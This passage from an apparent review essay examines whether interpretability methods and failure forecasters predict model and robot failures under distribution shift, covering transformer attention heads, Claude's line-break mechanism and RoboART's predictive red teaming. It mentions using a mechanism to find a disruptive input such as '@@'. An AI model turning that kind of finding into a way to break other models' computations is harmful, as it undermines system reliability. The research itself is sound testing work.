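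These tests measured how well the detector tracked the size of a change, not how much the change harmed the model's predictions. Two of the paper's examples show that these can differ. In one, a model correctly predicts an outcome by adding two features. In training, the first feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. The attributions change greatly, but adding the features still gives the right answer, so treating the shift as a sign of failure would raise a false alarm. In the other example, the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes. The attributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they also stay the same, even if the model's predictions are now badly wrong.

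In the 2022 workshop version of *Explanation Shift*, Mougan and colleagues described explanation shifts as a potentially better indicator of performance changes than existing techniques. But the 2025 version states that the method is "not able to predict the degradation of prediction performance", and it leaves open whether the approach works for images.

The chest X-ray results allow a rough comparison of changes in explanations and performance. The table gives the change in median enrichment over all flags and each network's average AUROC for detecting the findings shared by the two sites.

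| Network and new site | Change in enrichment | AUROC at the NIH | AUROC at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, Stanford | −0.010 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | −0.011 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| ViT, Stanford | +0.203 | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| ViT, Hanoi | +0.035 | 0.817 | 0.886 |

DenseNet's enrichment barely moved at either site, although its AUROC fell at Stanford and rose in Hanoi. ViT's enrichment rose sharply at Stanford while its AUROC fell, so anyone who took greater focus on the chest as a good sign would have been misled. Four comparisons are too few to show whether heatmaps can flag errors, and DenseNet's higher AUROC in Hanoi may partly reflect cleaner labels. A detector that used whole heatmaps might find patterns that enrichment misses. But to learn whether a classifier has become less accurate, a hospital would still have to test it on a sample of its own labelled X-rays.

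## Small transformers: reading the rule before the test

Chapagai and colleagues compared only two networks, too few to establish whether any internal feature is associated with failure at a new site. Much smaller networks take little enough computing power that researchers can train hundreds of them. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a single task. They tested whether each model's internal activity on familiar inputs predicted how the model would treat a kind of input absent from its training.

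### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each model read a string of up to 40 parentheses and answered true or false. One rule it could learn is to answer true if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A stricter rule also requires proper nesting, which means that the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from left to right.

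| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "(())" | true | true | training |
| "()))" | false | false | training |
| "())(" | true | false | new test only |

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get every answer right with either rule. As with the coin and the end wall in CoinRun, only a change in the data can separate the two rules. The out-of-distribution test had 1,000 strings that satisfied the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Li and colleagues scored it by the nesting rule, so a model that follows that rule scores 100% and a model that follows the counting rule scores 0%.

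The models had one, two or three layers and two or four attention heads per layer. The researchers trained them with one of three strengths of weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's weights towards zero. For each of the 18 combinations, they trained 15 models, using five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. The largest models had about 153,000 adjustable weights. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings from the training source.

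The models' scores on the new strings varied widely, which testing on familiar strings would not have revealed. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 61 of these had a single layer. Twenty-eight models scored at least 90%, all of them with two or three layers, but only three followed the nesting rule perfectly. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could shift a model's score by more than 90 percentage points.

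Eighteen of the one-layer models followed neither rule on the new strings. They answered true if the string began with an opening parenthesis and false otherwise, and scored about 55%. They cannot have used this heuristic on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the negative examples. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is left over from early training, and that the models learned to override it only on the kinds of string they trained on. In support, they note that many one-layer models seemed to go through a phase of using it during training, and that no model trained with weight decay still used it at the end.

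A perfect explanation of how these 18 models produced their answers on training strings would have described counting, and could therefore have led to the wrong forecast.

### A head that marks violations

At each position in a string, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then collects information from them in proportion to the weights. The weights add up to 1, and each head learns its own way of setting them.

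Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They defined the depth of position j as

d(j) = opening parentheses up to j − closing parentheses up to j.

A position with negative depth violates the nesting rule. In "()))", the depths are 1, 0, −1 and −2, so the last two positions are violations. Suppose a head gives the four positions weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.4, with the remaining 0.1 on the markers at either end. A cutoff of 0.3 separates the violations from the other positions, so the head counts as tracking violations on this string. The reverse pattern, with high weights on the other positions, also counts.

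A head counts as hierarchical if it tracks violations in this sense on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. This check is possible on the training data because many of the negative examples contain violations.

Tracking violations would help with nesting but not with counting, so one would predict that a model with a hierarchical head will nest. None of the one-layer models had such a head or learned to nest. If nesting means scoring above 50% on the new strings, the prediction had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68 among the 180 models with two or three layers.

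For a developer who wants a model that nests, finding a hierarchical head is strong evidence that the model will work, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that it will fail. Of the models that nested, 32% had no such head, possibly because a transformer can check nesting with nearly uniform attention weights, which would leave no visible pattern.

### The heads against the training settings

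A baseline forecaster could ignore the heads and consider only how the developers built and trained a model. To compare the two approaches, Li and colleagues fitted each kind of forecast on some models and measured its AUROC on others. They also tried five simple statistics of the attention weights that don't involve violations, such as the largest weight.

| Basis of the forecast | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar setting |
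|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Layers, heads per layer and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For the middle column, they repeatedly picked 150 of the 270 models at random and tested the forecast on the other 120. Forecasts based only on the training settings did best. Part of this success was easy, because the settings include the number of layers, and a one-layer model won't nest.

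For the last column, they held out all 30 models that shared a particular depth and weight decay. The training settings were almost useless for predicting how these models would behave, but the heads still gave a fairly good forecast. This test is closer to the situation of a developer with a new design and no record of how similar models behaved.

The heads also helped predict scores among models with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever scores on the new strings varied widely within such a group, the median for models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the bottom quartile for models with one. A forecaster would probably do better using both the heads and the settings than using either alone.

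The attention statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns, although they had no obvious meaning. So the concept of a violation made the forecast easier to understand but wasn't necessary for accuracy.

### The same idea with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger models that turned statements into questions. In training, a model might turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" It could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary. These were always the same word in the training sentences, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

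The 79 models differed essentially only in their random seeds, so a forecast based on the training settings could not have distinguished them. They are therefore a good test of whether looking inside a network improves the forecast.

The researchers looked for attention heads that, just before the model produced its question, put more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of sentences of the type used in training. Fifty-nine models had such a head in their first three layers. Predicting that these models would use the main-clause rule gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. On held-out models, the AUROC was 0.76.

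Those figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the main-clause rule. The heads did carry information, since roughly three quarters of the models with such a head followed that rule, compared with two fifths of those without. But predictions based on the heads would have been right for about 72% of the models, only slightly better than the 67% from predicting the main-clause rule every time.

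It is also surprising that this worked, because the main auxiliary in the training sentences is always the first auxiliary. A head that puts its weight there fits both rules, like the bright patch in the cheese maze. The researchers could link the pattern to one of the rules only by comparing dozens of models, which showed that it was more common among those that followed that rule.

### Heads that predict a rule and hinder it

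The obvious explanation for the parentheses result is that hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested this by ablating (disabling) the heads. They replaced each head's attention weights with equal weights on all earlier positions, so that no head could single out violations.

The result depended on the type of head. Some heads, the violation-detecting ones, consistently put more weight on violations. Others, which the researchers call sign-matching heads, did so only if the whole string ended at a negative depth, and otherwise put more weight on the other positions. Among models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

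Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads nest less on the new strings, as expected, but it made models with sign-matching heads nest more. Both types of head predicted nesting about equally well, yet the sign-matching heads apparently hindered it. Disabling heads one at a time, or replacing their weights with averages instead of equal values, had similar but weaker effects.

A head's presence can predict which rule a model will follow even if the head doesn't help carry out that rule, just as sandbags along a river predict flooding but reduce it. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they help on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

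The paper's appendix qualifies this result. The sign-matching heads that hindered nesting were the ones that matched signs on the new strings. A forecaster would have to identify heads from familiar strings, and a quarter of the sign-matching heads found there became violation detectors on the new ones. When the researchers grouped heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The heads that supported the forecast may therefore have contributed more to nesting than the main result suggests.

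In the question-forming models, disabling (ablating) the relevant heads changed the average score on the new sentences by less than one percentage point and did not affect accuracy on familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore describe the conflict between prediction and causation in the parentheses models as proof that such a conflict can happen, not as a general result.

Ablating the heads on familiar strings also poorly predicted how much they mattered on new ones. Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had a large effect on the new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings.

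### Does a forecast need to identify causes?

Many interpretability researchers treat intervention as the decisive test of an explanation. An early version of the parentheses study, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024), presented its findings as a challenge to that view. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models develop during training, argues that an interpretation should predict behaviour under controlled distribution shifts if it has found a real mechanism. The parentheses results are compatible with this, but they show that an interpretation can also predict correctly without having found the mechanism, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that it has.

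That may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model will fail. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts well. The wider proposal to judge explanations by their forecasts rests on similar reasoning.

Correlations can disappear when the conditions that produced them change. If a town stacks sandbags along every river as a precaution, sandbags no longer predict floods there. The AUROC of the hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were unfamiliar. If developers rewarded models for having hierarchical heads, the heads might become common in models that solve the task by counting. Dembinsky and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they trained classifiers to produce better heatmaps. Knowing what causes a correlation would help a forecaster judge when it will hold.

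The best evidence in favour of causes comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues' *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They used the internal activity of the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to predict whether it had answered a particular question correctly. They compared predictions from parts of that activity that cause the answer with predictions from parts that do not, across five tasks and ten kinds of altered prompt.

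In one task, the model reads that two people were working together and that one of them decided to give an object to someone, and it must name the other person. Earlier research had found that models store whether the answer is the first or the second name. The method proceeds in three steps:

1. Take pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly and swap parts of its internal activity between them, to find the part that holds this "first or second" variable.
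2. For a new prompt, copy that part into the model while it processes several familiar prompts.
3. Check whether the answers change accordingly. If the model chose the first name in the new prompt, it should now choose the first name in the familiar ones too.

The more consistently this works, the higher the method's estimate that the original answer is correct. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. For one altered prompt from each task, the table compares its AUROC with those of two baselines, the best of four confidence scores and a classifier trained to predict correctness from activity outside the causal variable. Half of the model's answers in every test set were wrong.

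| Task | Change to the prompt | Confidence | Non-causal activity | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the other person | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.541 | 0.997 |
| Is the price within a range? | Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.556 | 0.856 |
| Which country is a city in? | Examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.810 |
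| Avoid discussing Harry Potter | Reworded request | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. Its advantage was largest where researchers already understood how the model solves the task. The advantage was small on the multi-subject exam questions, where researchers knew little beyond how the model selects a lettered option.

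The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence also grew with the size of the shift. In the task about cities, the prompt begins with two examples. When both came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely changed, and confidence predicted errors as well as counterfactual simulation did (0.933 against 0.932). When both came from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The score for predicting errors from confidence dropped to 0.739, while the score for counterfactual simulation was still 0.931.

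Confidence was also hard to use because its usefulness depended on how the researchers computed it. With longer Harry Potter passages, a score based on the words that express the answer reached 0.931, while one based on the first words of the output reached 0.626. With the reworded request, the second score did better, at 0.739 compared with 0.491. Someone choosing between them before the change could easily have picked the wrong one.

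A signal can be useful without being causal. In the Suriname setting, the non-causal activity scored 0.837, well above the score for confidence. Some activity in early layers did strongly affect the answer but was still a poor sign of correctness, probably because the model computes it whether or not the final answer is right.

The two studies also answer different questions. Li and colleagues predicted which of many models would fail before the models received the new kind of string. Huang and colleagues flagged single errors by one model after the prompts had changed, like Tuesday's monitor in the warehouse. Their method needs the altered prompt as an input, so it could not have been used to predict that examples from Suriname would cause errors. Huang and colleagues also deliberately selected changes that lowered accuracy. Still, their result is much better for explanation-based monitoring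 than the result for heatmaps beside chest X-rays, and it held up against a reasonable baseline.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) measured whether a model uses the same circuit, or internal mechanism, across different versions of a task. In three case studies, this consistency predicted aspects of generalization, such as how well a model handles longer inputs or new combinations of familiar parts.

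### From a mechanism to a misleading input

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) came closer to the Monday task of naming a damaging change. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives words and parts of words as code numbers and cannot see the page, so it has to work out how much room is left on the line.

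Suppose the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current line has 42. The word "aluminum" and the space before it need nine more, which makes 51, so the model should start a new line. The researchers found attention heads that attend to the previous line break and help estimate how many characters have followed it. Other heads compare this count with the usual line width. Later layers combine the remaining space with the length of the word the model is about to produce. When the researchers replaced the internal count with the count for a different position, the model changed its prediction about the line break.

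Gurnee and colleagues then examined what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In records of code changes, some of these heads put weight on the symbol "@@", which separates parts of the record and can be a sensible place to start counting. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. When they inserted it into the aluminum example, keeping the line the same length, the heads put weight on the symbol and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

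They tried 180 two-character sequences in the same positions to check whether any odd insertion would do this. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those also looked like code or separators. Sequences that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

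Here the explanation came before the test, and it identified a specific change that turned out to be damaging. The 180 sequences provide a baseline that the Pong study lacked, since a sequence picked at random would probably have been fairly harmless. The same symbol also led the model to answer wrongly when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was longer.

This is still only one successful forecast about a narrow skill. The researchers found the other disruptive sequences by trying them, so we don't know how many they could have named in advance. Besides understanding the mechanism in the aluminum example, they had to search other kinds of text for places where the same heads behaved differently. That method may be useful for forecasting, because a component with two jobs could fail when a cue for one appears during the other.

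### What the method requires

Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules before they trained any models, and they built the test to distinguish between them. The hierarchical heads then helped predict which models would fail it. But by then the researchers had already thought of strings with balanced counts and incorrect nesting, a step that Hilton and colleagues missed in CoinRun. Even in this simple task, 18 models followed a third rule, which Li and colleagues found by looking at the models' answers to the new strings.

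The method also needs many models. A person could reason that a model with a hierarchical head will probably nest, but measuring how often that reasoning is right required many other models that had already been tested on the new strings. Developers can't train hundreds of copies of a large language model for this purpose. Li and colleagues add that the random seed and individual attention heads tend to matter less in larger models, which could make similar patterns harder to find.

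Some researchers are extending the population approach to the first stage of a language model's training. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that runs differing only in random seed develop markedly different internal representations early on, and that the differences persist. It also compares these representations with how well each model generalizes after further training.

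For a single large model, tools that read internal activity have so far done less well. *Would this change your answer?* gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of another model's behaviour and asked it to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour. Opus could use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, but it predicted no better with any of them than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them.

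*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether models that solve olympiad-level mathematics problems will still succeed on altered versions of them. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and a type of alteration, and may use the model's internal activity, its output probabilities or both. The organizers tried two simple methods on an eight-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A classifier that read the model's internal activity was right up to 58% of the time, and one based on signs of the model's confidence was right up to 69% of the time. These figures are uncertain by 7.5 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the ranking could easily change.

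## Robots: forecasting failure without an explanation

In the warehouse example, the engineer's forecast had to beat that of a colleague who had never seen the explanation. Roboticists have built automatic methods that also forecast failures without an explanation, because testing a robot in every new condition takes a lot of time, staff and hardware. The best of these methods rank environment changes by how much they will reduce the robot's performance, and researchers have checked the rankings on real robots. An explanation method that can't beat these forecasts would add little to them, however well it describes the robot's policy.

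### Predictive red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to find a robot policy's weaknesses without running the robot in the conditions that expose them. Their method, RoboART, needs the policy, its usual success rate and ordinary images from the robot's cameras:

1. Choose a list of environment changes, such as blue lighting or a person standing near the table.
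2. Use an image-editing model to add each change to images from the start of ordinary episodes. The model makes four versions of each image, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all.
3. Feed the edited images to the policy and record its internal activity.
4. Measure how far this activity is from the policy's activity on the most similar training images.
5. Flag an image as abnormal if the distance exceeds a threshold, and convert the share of flagged images into a predicted success rate.

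If x and y are the lists of numbers that describe the policy's activity on two images, the distance between them is

distance = 1 − (x · y) ÷ (|x| |y|).

It is 0 if the two lists are proportional to each other and grows as their patterns diverge. RoboART averages the distances to the few nearest training images. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags matches the policy's ordinary failure rate. The forecast for a change is then

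predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary episodes. The threshold will flag about 35 of every 100 ordinary images as abnormal. If it flags 80 of 100 images edited to show blue light, the predicted success rate under blue light is 20%. The 35 ordinary images it flags may not come from the episodes that failed. The method assumes that the policy fails more often when more images are abnormal.

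### Checking the forecasts on a real robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies trained to grasp objects using more than 3,000 demonstrations, all with the same lighting and a pink table background. One was a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one. The other was a hybrid that used a conventional motion planner for part of the movement. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions.

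The twelve changes were three colours of lighting, three colours of background, four distracting objects, a person close to the table and a different table height. The researchers ran each policy at least 20 times under each change, for a total of more than 500 trials. They also repeated the forecasts with real images of the changed scenes, to separate errors in the editing from errors in the rest of the method.

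| Images used for the forecast | Hybrid: rank correlation | Hybrid: average error | Diffusion: rank correlation | Diffusion: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.8 | 10 points | 0.7 | 19 points |
| Real | 0.6 | 20 points | 0.8 | 21 points |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean RoboART ranked the changes in exactly the right order. With twelve changes, a correlation of 0.8 would result if every change were about two places from its true position, and 0.7 if every change were nearly three places away. RoboART got the broad pattern right for the hybrid policy. It predicted that the distracting objects and the person would do little harm, lighting and background more, and table height the most.

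In the paper's main example, changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while having a person close to the table made little difference. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that people might expect the opposite, but they didn't ask anyone to forecast the results. RoboART also correctly predicted that blue light and a different table height would harm the diffusion policy more than the hybrid one. A forecaster who had looked only at the demonstrations could not have told the two policies apart.

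The measured success rates are uncertain. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a measurement from 20 trials will be off by about 9 points on average. The average forecast error of 10 points for the hybrid policy is therefore close to the best any forecaster could achieve in this test. The 19-point error for the other policy is about twice what noise alone would produce, although Majumdar and colleagues describe both errors as roughly within the range of noise.

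The forecasts also depend on how many training images the method uses for comparison and how many neighbours it averages over. Across the settings the researchers tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. The main results use settings close to the best for each policy. With the hybrid policy's settings, the diffusion policy's rank correlation would have been 0.52. Someone making a forecast before any trials would not know which settings to choose.

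Better image editing might not help much, since forecasts from real images were no more accurate overall. That comparison is rough because the researchers had only about 20 real images per change, compared with 100 edited ones. The usual threshold also flagged most of the diffusion policy's real images, so the researchers loosened it by assuming an ordinary success rate of 80%.

Majumdar and colleagues then used the forecasts to improve the hybrid policy. They collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, blue background and a different table height) and continued training. Success rates in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. They also rose two- to fivefold under the other lighting and background colours, for which the researchers had collected no new data. But the researchers didn't test collecting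 the same amount of data in randomly chosen conditions, so we don't know how much of the gain came from using the forecasts.

### What a ranked list leaves out

RoboART comes closer to the engineer's task of predicting failures in advance than almost any of the explanation studies. It uses no data from the changed conditions, covers harmless changes as well as harmful ones, and gives each change a number that can be checked in trials. In the Pong tree study, by comparison, the researchers tested only changes they expected to do harm.

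However, RoboART gives no reason for a failure. A low score for blue light doesn't show whether the policy can no longer find the object or misjudges where to close the gripper. An engineer who knew the reason could anticipate trouble from changes not on the list. RoboART covers only listed changes that are visible in an image, so it would miss a heavier object that looks the same.

RoboART might also miss the kind of failure seen in CoinRun. Trinh and colleagues found signs that the CoinRun agent's late layers do not represent the coin. If so, moving the coin would hardly change the activity in those layers, and a method that checks them for abnormal activity would predict success. Nobody seems to have tried RoboART on such an agent.

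### Predicting generalization from the weights

Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, didn't use a list of changes. They trained 3,000 CoinRun agents on 20 levels each and measured each agent's average reward on 500 new levels. They then trained another network to predict that average from an agent's weights alone. One version of this predictor processed all the weights as if they were an image, while another received only summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the smallest weight. They did the same for gridworld agents that had each trained on a single layout.

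In the gridworld, the correlation between predicted and actual reward was 0.941 for the predictor that used all the weights and 0.885 for the one that used summary statistics. In CoinRun, the correlations were 0.423 and 0.568 respectively, so even the better predictor accounted for about a third of the variation between agents. Moulin and colleagues also added the predicted score to the training objective, and these agents earned more reward on new levels in both games.

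The predictor gives each agent a single score and doesn't identify any change that would harm its performance. As in Hilton's experiment, the new CoinRun levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so an agent that would run past a moved coin could still get an excellent score. Moulin and colleagues didn't compare their predictor with the simplest baseline, the agent's reward on its own training levels. A developer would also have to train and test a large collection of agents before the method could predict anything.

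### Running the policy in a learned simulator

A world model is a network that takes camera images and a robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. A policy can respond to these generated images as it would to real ones, while a person or another model judges whether the policy completes the task.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined a world model with image editing. They edited an image from the robot's overhead camera, generated matching views for its other three cameras, and ran the policy for eight seconds of generated video. Then they rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. The study covered eight versions of a policy, five tasks and more than 1,600 real trials.

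For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that adding an unfamiliar soft toy would do the least harm, a coloured cloth on the table more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The real trials showed the same order, and predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. But the comparison covered only four kinds of change, so it is weaker evidence than the same correlation over RoboART's twelve would be. The predicted success rates were also lower than the real ones.

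The videos show something about how the policy fails, which RoboART's scores do not. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana. Many failures with unfamiliar objects followed this pattern, so an engineer could reasonably expect similar trouble with untested objects. In another generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a red block, and the researchers reproduced this behaviour with real props. Choromanski and colleagues point out that RoboART relies on a heuristic applied to the first image, but they did not compare the two methods' accuracy.

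Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement with reality in *RoboWorld*. They ran eight policies through 4,186 generated episodes, and the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. The scores are useful for choosing between policies, but they don't show which change would make a particular policy fail.

A simulator can rank policies well and still miss the changes that break them. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on pairs of similar scenes that differed in something like the position or size of an object. They chose pairs where a policy's success rate dropped from one scene to the other in a conventional simulator. For one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' results understated the drop. If moving a basket cut the success rate from 80% to 20%, but the world model showed a fall to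 only 65%, an engineer would mistake a serious weakness for a minor one. Because every pair included a drop, the test measured missed failures but not false alarms.

The world models also misrepresented how policies fail. Zhang and colleagues separated planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, from failures to carry out a sensible plan. The predicted frequencies of these failures were off by 15.9 to 33.5 points on average, depending on the world model. Even the model that tracked success rates best was poor at reproducing the stage of the task at which different policies failed. The banana video was useful, but an engineer should check what such a video shows on the robot before relying on it.

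Forecasts miss some failures partly because world models often generate success where the real outcome is failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 484 movement sequences that had failed in a conventional simulator. A standard world model rated about 80% of them as likely successes. Further training on verified failures reduced this to between 30% and 43% in four training runs, but in one of those runs, the share of successful sequences wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of real successes as failures, so its ratings were no use for forecasting.

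Other researchers have tried different remedies. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports cutting the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 points across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The baseline often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. *StressDream* (2026) describes steering a world model towards plausible failures, because ordinary generation often misses them. Someone has to describe the failure in words first, so the method is better suited to checking a suspected weakness than to finding an unknown one.

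The Veo simulator underestimated success, so an engineer can't correct all these errors by making every forecast more pessimistic. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that good agreement applies only to the policies and measures researchers have tested, and that a simulator may need checking again after developers update the policy.

### Warnings during a task

Runtime monitors also predict failure, but only after the environment has changed and the robot has started work. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that raises an alarm when recent images are unfamiliar to the policy and its planned actions are also highly uncertain. They calibrated it on 10 to 50 successful runs of each task and needed no examples of failure.

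Across three simulated and two real tasks, the monitor caught 91% of failures, on average after about 30% of the maximum episode length. It also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When Römer and colleagues let either sign trigger the alarm by itself, the false alarm rate rose to 95%. Policies can often cope with unfamiliar scenes. This is also a problem for RoboART, which treats unfamiliarity as a sign of failure.

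No study appears to have compared a ranking like RoboART's with one an analyst derived from an explanation. The nearest comparisons concern monitors for vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into robot movements. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for signs of imminent failure in one such model's internal activity and tests whether they carry over from one type of image change to another, though on only five tasks. Two other studies test whether such a monitor works better with readable features.

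*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from three models. A feature gets a name, such as "gripper near the bowl", only if it reliably matches that concept. The paper compares a monitor that uses the named features with one that uses all the internal activity. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) makes a similar comparison without requiring features to have names. It also estimates when each failing run became unrecoverable by restarting the simulator from saved moments and checking whether the policy could still succeed. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for detecting failures.

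| Study | Model and test | All activity | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA, three sets of simulated tasks | 1.00, 0.91, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.89, 0.92 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | LingBot-VLA, two simulated tasks | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.58, 0.72 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | π0.5, simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | π0.5, two tasks on a real robot | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.60 |
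| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA, whole run | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Rogers and colleagues | OpenVLA, while recovery was still possible | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Using readable features reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes helped. For π0.5 in simulation, it halved the false alarms from 6% to 3% of successful runs. Rogers and colleagues found an advantage while recovery was still possible, but it is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Their monitor was also hard to use in practice. With a sensitive threshold, it gave a timely warning for 88% of failures but raised a false alarm in 64% of successful runs, and a strict threshold reduced these figures to 33% and 14%. Both studies also tried a simple baseline that ignores the network's internal activity. Ahmed and colleagues' baseline raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful ones. It reacted 49 to 158 steps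 after the failure began, compared with 10 to 28 for the named features. In the early and middle parts of a run, Rogers and colleagues' monitors predicted the outcome more accurately than always guessing the more common one. The policy's uncertainty about its own actions, which Römer and colleagues used in their monitor, would be a harder baseline to beat.

Named features should also help indicate what is going wrong. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write a short diagnosis from the record of active features. For OpenVLA, the language model identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record.

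## The proposal to judge explanations by the forecasts they support

Comparing explanations against methods such as RoboART treats the explanations as forecasting tools. Some researchers want to judge explanations in general by their predictive power instead of by how sensible they look.

### From task-based evaluation to scientific prediction

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers largely judged explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation. In the most demanding kind, experts use an explanation to help them do real work, such as diagnosing patients. A less demanding kind gives ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding kind involves no people and scores a formal property of the explanation, such as the size of a decision tree. This last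 kind makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

Two of their simplified tasks are close to forecasting. Later user studies adopted the first kind, forward simulation. In the second, counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the system's output and works out what would have to change to produce a different one. This is similar to identifying an environment change that would make an agent fail, but it applies to only a single input.

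Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted explanations partly because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail. Forecasts are valuable for the same reason, but this also makes them hard to test, because a test has to use some list of situations.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic hoped that interpretability could become a test of whether models that seem safe in training will be safe in use. They recognized that this would require their analysis to hold outside the training distribution. They lacked rigorous ways to check whether the features they had found captured the model's computations.

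Lee and colleagues set out three requirements for a claim about a model. It should be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the same method finds the same mechanism again after small changes. It should also be predictive, meaning it states what will happen under conditions nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods, including probing, which trains a simple classifier on a network's internal activity.

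| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

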